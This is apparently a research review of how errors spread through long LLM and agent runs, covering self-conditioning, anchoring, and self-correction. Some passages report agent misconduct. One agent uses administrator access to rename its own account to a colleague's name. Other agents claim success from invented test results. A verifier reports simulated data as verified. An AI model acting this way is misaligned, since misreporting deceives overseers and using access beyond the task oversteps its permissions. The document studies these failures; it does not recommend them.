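The Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment stopped self-conditioning when thinking was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of earlier answers that were wrong, even when all of them were.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may benefit because the program deletes their thinking after each turn, so they approach every turn afresh. The researchers noticed that the thinking text did not refer back to earlier answers, which supports the second reason. But this also leaves open whether the models were updating the previous total or ignoring it and adding up all the values again. Adding them up again would give the true total, but this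 would count as a wrong update if the previous total was false.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed reasoning. The researchers had to leave the earlier reasoning in the context because these models stopped reasoning if earlier turns showed only answers. The Gemma3 models therefore differed from the thinking Qwen3 models in both training and history, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

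Later work casts some doubt on both reasons. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, then tested them with three wrong answers in their earlier turns. On social-reasoning questions, ordinary training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.3%. When the training prompts also contained wrong answers, accuracy rose to 65.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern, although on logical reasoning neither kind of training helped Qwen3-4B. Rewarding correct answers is therefore not always enough, and a model may also need practice with conversations that already contain mistakes. Models that write long thinking text probably get some of this practice, because that text includes their own mistakes during training.

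Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also be harmful. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a 128-bit code derived from a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model completed 34 hashes through one provider, and 21 were correct. Another 71 runs through that provider produced no hash, but these include runs that the researchers abandoned during development. Without the earlier reasoning, the model usually began to loop or stopped within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same reasoning into the model's ordinary output did not help.

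In these failures the model lost useful notes rather than a record of its mistakes, so they are not self-conditioning. They do suggest that deleting old thinking helps only when the model can work out each step from what remains. It can do this in the running-sum task because the dictionary and all the user's words are still there. But an agent halfway through a long task may have recorded its plan only in the thinking that was deleted.

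Thinking also does not protect models when the errors are whole arguments. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve, and told them to check each one first. The problems were ones that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems, with each set weighted equally (own calculation).

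| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | 23% |

The two frontier models lost only 2 or 3 points, but both Qwen3 models lost about 15, even though thinking models from the same family had ignored wrong totals in the running sum. A wrong total is a single number that the model can replace by adding again, whereas in this test the instructions made the model read a full line of wrong reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also found that on an arithmetic puzzle, solutions were closer in structure to the wrong ones when the model had seen those first. Thinking fixed self-conditioning for short wrong answers to a simple task in one family of models, which is too narrow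 a result to show that it does so in general.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

All these experiments used planted errors. A model's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible, and they occur more often on steps that are hard for the model. A planted error could therefore have a smaller effect than a real one if the model detects it, or a larger effect if it makes the whole history look careless.

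Nam and colleagues' results suggest that errors can affect a model even if they do not resemble its own. They planted randomly chosen wrong options as earlier answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions, then asked seven small models the same questions again. After five planted errors, between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers were the planted option, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options (own calculation). Accuracy also fell further with more planted errors. Across three of the models and six question sets, it dropped by 10% to 42% after one error and by 24% to 62% after five.

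Nam and colleagues also found this effect in larger models. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong answers in the model's earlier turns, using ones that the model often produced on its own where these were available. The wrong answers reduced accuracy by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems and 36% on coding problems. The coding figure comes from 50 problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so it is not typical of coding in general.

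A single wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 39% and 45% on the same two kinds of problem. The user's errors therefore misled the models at least as easily as errors that appeared to be their own. On controversial questions, however, the models changed sides more often after an opposing view in their own earlier turns (28% of cases) than after one from the user (18%). Self-conditioning may be mostly a general sensitivity to errors in the context, with no extra weight on the model's own words.

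These experiments repeat the same question, so much of the loss comes from copying an old answer. An agent usually faces a new step each time, so the running sum is a closer match, though its steps are much simpler than an agent's. Nobody seems to have tested the frontier models of late 2026 on the running sum with an altered history. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions in a single turn in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but that test contained no earlier errors.

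A single error in a model's reasoning often does no lasting harm. In an experiment reported in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a correct solution and had the model continue from there. By their corrected count, the model reached a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, fixed the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 45.3%. A simpler scoring rule had put wrong answers at 43.0%, so the estimate depends heavily on the scoring method.

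On very easy steps, an error can persist without self-conditioning, that is, without causing new errors. In a further experiment with the ledger in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a program added 10 to one entry in the running count. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, and the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

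The same counter was very sensitive to other text. It made no errors in 8,000 steps of the basic task, but it failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. It rarely recovered after failing, and on one machine 5,072 of 8,000 counts were wrong. The first error in each run came after a correct count, and most of the later ones could have been carried over from earlier wrong counts, so these results don't establish self-conditioning, although they could be mistaken for it.

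Shorter runs of 200 steps show that the extra length was not the whole problem. With the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. Adding an exact reminder of the count before every record eliminated these failures, while neutral text of the same length left 19 runs with errors. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, four then stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a time and failed again, and five never returned to the correct count. The reminders came from a program that had the true count, which a deployed agent may not have.

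Pai and Xian found a similar pattern in their hash experiment. They inserted the first error from each failed run into an otherwise correct MD5 program and calculated the resulting hash. They concluded that each failed run had a single original error, which spread through the remaining calculations. If so, the first error led to no new ones. But a wrong 32-bit number looks as random as a right one, so the history gave the model no obvious sign that it had become unreliable. Self-conditioning may require the model to detect its errors, at least implicitly.

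### Estimates from real agent runs

The researchers who ran the running-sum experiment also looked for self-conditioning in practical agents, using another group's notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that something like it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop).

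These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results. The researchers looked for notes that described an agent repeating its mistakes, planning poorely because of earlier errors, or misjudging its progress from its own outputs. An agent that repeatedly searches the same shop may be copying its earlier behaviour, but it may also have no better idea what to do. A poor plan based on a false belief can be an error carried over from an earlier step. The sample also contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents made similar mistakes and still succeeded. Nobody changed the history and reran the agents, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* cautions that judging single steps in these tasks is subjective.

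It is also hard to tell from a record where a run first went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could do this. The models identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 7.2% to 26.8% of software engineering runs. GPT-5.5's score rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps counted as correct. That may be close enough to help a programmer find a bug, but being off by three steps can reverse the apparent order of two neighbouring errors and lead to the wrong conclusion about which caused the other.

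## Tracing a wrong intermediate result through a long run

*Anchoring* means continuing to rely on an earlier intermediate result despite evidence against it. The result may be a number, a plan or a belief about the environment, and the agent may keep it in the context or in a file that it reads again later. An agent can also carry an error forward without having seen any evidence against it. In the ledger experiment, the model kept counting from an altered number but soon dropped it when reminded of the true count. To establish anchoring, an analyst therefore has to show from the record that the model had contrary evidence in its context.

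### Following one wrong belief

An analyst usually works backwards from the visible symptom through the steps that reused the wrong result to the step that introduced it. The analyst then reads every observation in between for anything that conflicts with the result. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *SIRCA* that a later step may use information from an earlier one without inheriting its error, so shared data does not prove propagation. They also note that the origin may be an action the agent never took, such as a missing check, which a search for false statements will not find.

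*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line coding agents, describes two runs that show why searching for contrary evidence matters. In one, a Gemini model had to create a shared directory in a specified location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error saying that sudo was not found. The agent then ran a single line with two commands, one to create the directory without sudo and one to add a user group with sudo. It got the same error, concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory, and eventually created it somewhere else. Its final check displayed the access rules it had set, but on the wrong directory.

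The second message was evidence against the agent's conclusion. The agent had joined the commands with "&&", which runs the second only if the first succeeds, so a message about sudo meant that the directory already existed. The agent tried the same pattern in another location, got the same message and again concluded that it could not create directories. This is anchoring, because that evidence was in the context each time.

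In the other run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's directory. The command failed to take it there but printed nothing, as it does when it works. The agent then wrote all the pages in the wrong place, and saw the first error message only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Until then the context held no clear evidence of the mistake, so the steps in between contain carried errors but no anchoring. The agent could have discovered the problem with a one-word command that prints the current directory.

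### The agent that renamed its own account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 office tasks, in which agents use internal websites and message colleagues played by a language model. In one task, the agent must ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the released log of an attempt at this task by Amazon's Nova Pro model.

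| Part of the trace | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, opens the user administration page and changes its own account's name to "Alex Turner". |
| Reuse | After guessed addresses and web searches fail, it opens a direct message to another colleague, Mike Chen, greets him as Alex and asks for the repository's address. It then reports 81 times that it is waiting for Alex Turner. |
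| Evidence against | The user directory lists two people called Alex Turner, and the header of the message names Mike Chen. |
| Symptom | The run ends after 22 minutes. The agent has copied nothing, and its account still has the wrong name. |

A short description of a failure can easily misplace its origin. Xu and colleagues described the incident in two sentences, as a case in which the agent could not find the right person and renamed another user. The log shows that the agent renamed itself, and that it opened the administration page with its second browser action.

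Wang and colleagues' choice of the renaming as the origin of the error is also open to doubt. The agent wrote to Mike Chen, whose name it had never changed, and not to the renamed account. After sending that message, it believed that Alex had received the question, so it kept waiting. Nothing in the log proves that the renaming led to the wrong recipient. A researcher could test this by restoring the account's name just before the message and rerunning the agent several times from that point. If the agent still wrote to the wrong person as often as it did with the changed name, the renaming was a separate error.

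The 81 waiting turns make up about 83% of the agent's 98 actions (own calculation). Although all 81 repeat a single false belief, an assessor who marked each one as wrong would find that almost every error was followed by another, and would estimate a degree of dependence close to 1. Each turn without a reply made it less likely that the message had reached someone who could answer it, but the agent kept waiting despite this growing evidence. The run illustrates the mechanism in a weak model from 2024 and can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

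### Evidence that agents leave unused

To measure how common such failures are, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents divide the work. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. In those 88, the error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the run's length, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later.

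In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these 60 runs are 88% of the 68. In one example, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

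By this count, up to 63% of the failed runs involved anchoring (own calculation). The true share may be lower, because in 32 of the 68 runs the evidence was already available when the error occurred. An agent that misreads a page and sticks to its misreading has failed to use the evidence, but the earlier result may not be the cause. In the other 36 runs, the evidence came after the error, which fits anchoring better.

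In 34 runs, the agent responded to a problem in some way, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form.

The study found no full corrections largely because of how it selected errors. For each failed run, the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, which excluded any error the agents had fully corrected. The agents did make such corrections. Human labellers had earlier marked a decisive mistake in each Who&When run, and in 11 runs that mistake came before the error that Wang and colleagues chose as the origin. Most of these earlier mistakes were real errors that the agents later repaired. The study therefore describes how uncorrected errors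 persist, and cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate.

Choosing the earliest error also makes origins look early. Suppose that a run contains m errors, each sufficient to cause the failure, at random points. The median position of the earliest one is then

1 − 0.5^(1/m)

This is 0.5 for one error, 0.29 for two and 0.21 for three (own calculations). Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs, so selection probably explains only part of the earliness. Many of the runs were also short. In a nine-step run, which was typical for one of the two main systems, 18% of the length is about the second step.

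Claude, a language model, annotated every run, using a separate instance for each, and the study reports no comparison with human annotators using the same protocol. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the one human labellers marked as the decisive mistake, although the two labels are defined differently. Claude's annotations may be unreliable, because the frontier models tested in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* usually missed the exact first mistake. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also see a contradiction in an observation that looked harmless at the time.

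Two other features of the runs limit what can be inferred from the figures about a single agent. When several agents share a task, one may see the evidence while another acts on the wrong belief, whereas a single agent normally has the evidence and the belief in one context. Also, about 16 of the 95 runs (own calculation) ended because a content filter crashed the system, which then submitted an answer that no agent had written. The agents in those runs might have used the evidence later if the runs had continued.

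### Coding runs that include successes

Zhao and colleagues avoid several of these problems. They studied 1,794 runs (1,184 failed and 610 successful) by single coding agents, covering seven models in three agent programs. Claude drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run in full and settled every label. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

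Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Both studies thus found early errors and late symptoms, despite their different agents and tasks. Zhao and colleagues also marked the point after which the agent never correctly recovered, at a median of step 12. Because the gaps between the error and this point varied so widely, the typical gap was still only one step. There was no gap in 39% of failures and a gap of more than ten steps in 239 runs.

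The successful runs provide a comparison that Wang and colleagues' study lacks. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but the agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures. This suggests that using evidence of an error matters more than receiving it. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers counted responses throughout the successful runs but only those before the point of no recovery in the failed ones.

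After the point of no recovery, agents in 24% of the failed runs mainly tried to fix a problem they had wrongly diagnosed, and agents in 15% mainly repeated the same approach. These runs accounted for 68% of all the steps agents took after that point (own calculation). In 26% of the failed runs, agents claimed success based on evidence they had invented, and 84% of these inventions began at or after the point of no recovery. An invented test result is a new error, so an uncorrected mistake may lead to new errors as well as being carried forward. However, an agent that cannot do a task may invent a result regardless of why it cannot do it.

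### Errors the agent could have noticed

An agent can anchor on a result despite contrary evidence only if it had that evidence. Zhao and colleagues sorted decisive errors by cause. The table regroups their categories by what would have exposed the error at the time (own calculations).

| What would have exposed the error | Causes included | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text already in the context | Neglected requirement, misread output, ignored warning | 23.4% |
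| A check that the agent did not make | Unverified assumption, action before basic checks | 34.4% |
| Knowledge or skill that the agent lacked | Missing knowledge, failure to carry out a sound plan | 32.8% |
| Nothing within the agent's control, or unclear | Outside obstacle, other | 9.4% |

Zhao and colleagues combine the first two rows and conclude that most failures come from misusing available information, but this counts information the agent could have obtained along with information it had already read. In the website run, nothing in the context contradicted the agent's assumption for twenty steps. The boundary between the rows is also uncertain, because the researchers classed the error about the missing sudo program as an unverified assumption even though the evidence against it was on the screen. The share of errors that the context could have exposed therefore lies between 23%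 and 58%.

Evidence of an error may be hard to recognise without knowing how the run ends, even when it is in the context. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asking whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. Given just the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that had. When it also received the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%. The share rose most for neglected requirements, from 3% to 22%. The model could not run commands in this test, so an agent at the same point could have learned more by checking.

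These differences affect how to measure anchoring. A fair rate counts only runs in which the agent read contrary evidence while it could still act on it. In runs without such evidence, as with the false expense records in Swain and Guttmann's tax example, the error carries over completely, but this is not evidence of anchoring.

### Experiments with wrong steps and early guesses

Records of failed runs cannot show how the agent would have done without the wrong result, so anchoring also has to be studied in controlled experiments.

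In an early study, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples before each question. They inserted extra steps into the examples' reasoning but left the questions and final answers correct. The table shows accuracy on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8.

| Inserted steps per example | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
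|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

Wrong steps did much more damage than irrelevant ones, so the extra text alone does not explain the loss. On another task, turning sentences into sequences of commands, both did about equal damage. But the wrong steps were in examples for the model to imitate, not in its own work on the question. More recently, Cheng and colleagues came closer to an agent's situation by giving models whole wrong solutions to the problem they were asked to solve.

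Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied wrong results that models produce themselves. They split complete instructions for tasks such as coding or word problems into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last piece adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Three hours is a reasonable answer until that piece arrives and changes the right answer to five. A model is anchored if it still builds on its earlier answer of three.

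Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% when the instruction was given in full to 65% when it came in pieces. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces at once in a list kept 95% of their original performance. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. Results also became much less predictable. A model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction differed by an average of 50 points, as one would expect if much depends on an early guess.

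A further test separates the effect of the conversation's history from the effect of the information in it. GPT-4o solved 90.9% of tasks when it received all the pieces in one list, 59.1% when they came one at a time, and 76.6% when a final message then repeated them all. If tasks solved before that message count as solved, the reminder led to a solution in about 43% of the remaining conversations. Given only the list, the model would have solved at least 78% of those same tasks (own calculations). It had all the information in both cases, so something in the history lowered its success rate.

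The model's own answers may not be the cause, because the history also contains the user's fragmentary messages and is longer. Laban and Hayashi's analysis suggests that models answer prematurely and then rely too much on those answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame a failure to understand what the user wants. Both explanations could be true, since an early misunderstanding can produce the premature answer that the model later relies on. To tell them apart, researchers would have to replace the model's earlier answers while keeping the user's messages unchanged.

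The effect has persisted in newer tests. Five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) scored 14 to 22 points lower when the information came in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require several facts, and letting the model search for documents did not eliminate it. But the loss does not seem to be a fixed limit on what models can do. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in conversations as they would with the full instruction, after which the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

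### When an intermediate result is safe to reuse

An agent often has to keep earlier results, because starting again after every failure would repeat a great deal of correct work. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how accurate a check must be before an agent can rely on the results it keeps. In the paper's procedure, a model proposes a result for a step, and a check accepts or rejects it. The first accepted result is added to what later steps read. If the check rejects R proposals in a row, the run stops.

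Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects a proposal, and α the chance that an accepted result is wrong. If everything before the step is correct, the step fails with probability

ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R)α

The first term is the chance that the check rejects every proposal, and the second is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. More attempts reduce the first term but have no effect on α, because a check that lets through a wrong result on the first attempt is just as likely to do so on the tenth. If ρ and α are upper limits at every step, all N steps are correct with probability of at least

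[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

With 100 steps and α = 0.01, this guarantee cannot exceed 37%, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. To guarantee 95%, α must be below about 0.0005, or about one wrong result per 1,950 accepted (own calculations). A check that seems accurate on single steps can therefore be far too weak for a long run.

The guarantee assumes that rejected proposals have no effect on later proposals, though it does not require the steps to be independent. An ordinary agent keeps its failed attempts in the context, where they can affect the next one. The formula also describes the worst case, in which no later step repairs a wrong result once the check has accepted it. An agent that acts on contrary evidence can do better, while one anchored to its earlier result comes close to the worst case.

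Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test the formula. The researchers gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and measured success on the second. Four DeepSeek models solved it 36.2% of the time without anything from the first problem, 57.2% with the first answer, and 58.3% with the first answer and its reasoning. The first answer could not help to solve the second problem, so these gains do not show a benefit from reuse. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the improvement.

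Another comparison covered eight models and two ways of choosing which first answers to pass on, the answer key and a majority vote among the model's own attempts. Success on the second problem differed by at most 1.6 points between the two methods. A wrong result may do little harm to work that does not need it, although the vote may also have picked mostly correct answers. Measuring the risk of reuse directly would require pairs in which the second problem takes the first answer as its input.

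## Deciding whether a model's check of its own work counts

An agent can try to stop a wrong result from spreading by reviewing its work before it continues. An analyst then has to decide whether to count the review as a separate safeguard. In Swain and Guttmann's generator example, an inspector who misses one mistake in ten cuts the chance of an unrecovered error to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. An agent's review deserves similar credit only if it catches the agent's own errors. The same model does the reviewing, usually with the wrong result and the reasoning behind it still in the context, so whatever caused the error may also keep the model from noticing it.

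*Intrinsic self-correction* is a model's attempt to fix its own output without outside information. To succeed, the model must notice that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. It can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. For example, the agent whose running total ended at 106 instead of 96 might notice that 106 looks too high, but it would still have to find the faulty additions at turns 3 and 5 and then correct every total from turn 3 onwards.

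### Gains that depended on the answer key

Early work on self-correction reported large gains from having models criticise and revise their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated these experiments with and without an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds.

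| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two rounds, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In the version with the answer key, a program stopped the reviews as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore didn't have to detect its own errors and couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. Much of the gain also required no skill at correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would correct half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% (own calculation).

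Every model that Huang and colleagues tested on these two sets of questions became less accurate after reviewing its answers without the answer key. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one review, so the review must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and more if it corrected any of the nine it had first got wrong (own calculation).

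Huang and colleagues found two other ways to overstate a check's value. One is to ignore how many responses it uses. On school mathematics, three copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other is to give the model a poor prompt for its first attempt. In a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had given the full requirements only at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and the review lowered this to 75.1%.

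### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first logical mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best model at finding these mistakes, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 52.87% of the solutions. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly with each other on the four tasks they labelled. When a model examined every step separately, it was more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none.

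To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake, the researchers gave a program the mistake's location. The program deleted that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then rewrote the step, with up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and finished the solution. For comparison, the researchers repeated this from randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location |
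|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the error's location helped on every task, which supports the conclusion that finding errors was the main obstacle. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The procedure also removed the mistake from the context before the model tried again, so it tested how well a model does from a clean history. That is easier than recognising and rejecting an error the model can still read.

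Newer models still have trouble locating errors. The frontier models tested in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also usually missed the exact first mistake in computer-use runs, and the best score was 32.3%. These runs averaged around 30 steps of commands and code, and human annotators also agreed less often about them, so the results do not show a decline since GPT-4.

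A better model may also be worse at fixing the errors it still makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors in a comparison of three models, while the strongest model corrected 16.7%. The strongest model's rate is uncertain because it was right 94% of the time, which left few errors to count. If the pattern is real, an analyst cannot apply an older model's miss rate to a newer one with a lower basic error probability, because the newer model's remaining errors are the ones a review is most likely to miss.

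### Challenges that overturn right answers

A model can revise its answer without having found anything wrong with it. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

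Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes carried some information about which answers were wrong. This was not enough to help, because most of the answers were right to begin with. GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy and changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, its accuracy would have dropped by nearly six points (own calculation), and it actually dropped by 6.4.

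The challenge "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The second version includes the user's opinion, so it measures deference to the user as well as self-checking. An agent reviewing its own work is in a situation closer to the first. But even the neutral version lowered accuracy, so the fact that a model often changes its answer when told to reconsider is not enough to show that the instruction helps.

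Laban and colleagues trained one small model further on artificial conversations of this kind, which reduced the drop by 60%. All ten of their models date from 2023 or earlier, and more recent work has focused on why a model misses errors in its own text.

### The same error under a different label

A model might miss an error in its own output because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has that knowledge but does not apply it to its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error both in the model's own turn and in a user's message. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the necessary knowledge. Tsui tested 14 models that answered without thinking, and counted an error as corrected if the model reached the right final answer. The table shows miss rates calculated for this report from the average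 accuracies.

| Type of error | Missed in the model's own turn | Missed in a user's message | Missed in its own turn after adding "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 50% | 9% | 4% |
| Mistake inserted into school mathematics | 82% | 12% | 20% |
| Mistake from a model's solution to a harder problem | 80% | 38% | 50% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot", which is one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy on errors in its own turn to its accuracy on the same errors in a user's message. The average is 64.5%. Analysts should not use this figure as a miss rate, because a model that corrected 5% of errors in both places would have a blind spot of zero but would miss 95% of the errors.

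The experiment isolates the effect of the label rather than authorship, since the model had not written the error in either version. An error in a user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to respond. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the conversational role. Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the results don't show how the word affects right answers. The FlipFlop results suggest that a prompt to reconsider could also lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones.

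Results were much less encouraging for errors that models had really made. Tsui took mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own answers and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They must have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the remaining errors, so presenting those errors as a user's could not help. The repeated misreading in Swain and Guttmann's tax example carries the same danger.

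*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that labels also affect whether a model openly rejects an error. The researchers inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, selected 30 tasks in which the model then failed to correct it, and asked for a review. Qwen2.5-72B identified the wrong claim in 16.7% of the mathematics tasks. When they repeated the claim word for word as an entry in the agent's memory, the rate rose to 70%. Repeating it inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition was not the main cause of the increase. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

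However, the memory label made little difference to the final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the wrong claim. Counting explicit corrections therefore leaves out these cases, and a higher count does not prove that fewer errors remain. Labeling a claim as coming from outside also does not always help. Nam and colleagues found that a user's wrong suggestion misled models at least as easily as a wrong answer in the models' own turns.

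### Reasoning models and training for self-correction

Reasoning models provide the best argument for crediting a self-check. They often reject a line of argument partway through their thinking and try another, and Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sets of errors, Qwen3-32B missed 96% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off and 11% with thinking on, while DeepSeek-R1 missed 9% (own calculations from Tsui's accuracies). The 11% and 9% are close to the 0.1 chance of missing an error that Swain and Guttmann gave their inspector.

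The evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. Tsui's three sets consist of trivial questions and mathematics problems, each with one definite answer. A further test included one reasoning model, which missed 31% of the errors in logical deduction and 5% in tracking shuffled objects (own calculations). In all these tasks the full problem remains in the context, so the model can solve it again. An agent halfway through a software project usually cannot do that. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, complete but wrong solutions still misled reasoning models.

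An analyst must also avoid counting the same corrections twice. A reasoning model backtracks before it produces the output that an assessor marks. If the basic error probability comes from outputs written with thinking on, it already accounts for those corrections. Only a review after the output can count as an additional safeguard.

Training seems to be the main source of the ability. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the examples that developers use to train models. The typical example for an ordinary model contained none, while the median was 30 in one large collection of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning texts, which reduced its blind spot by an average of 76%.

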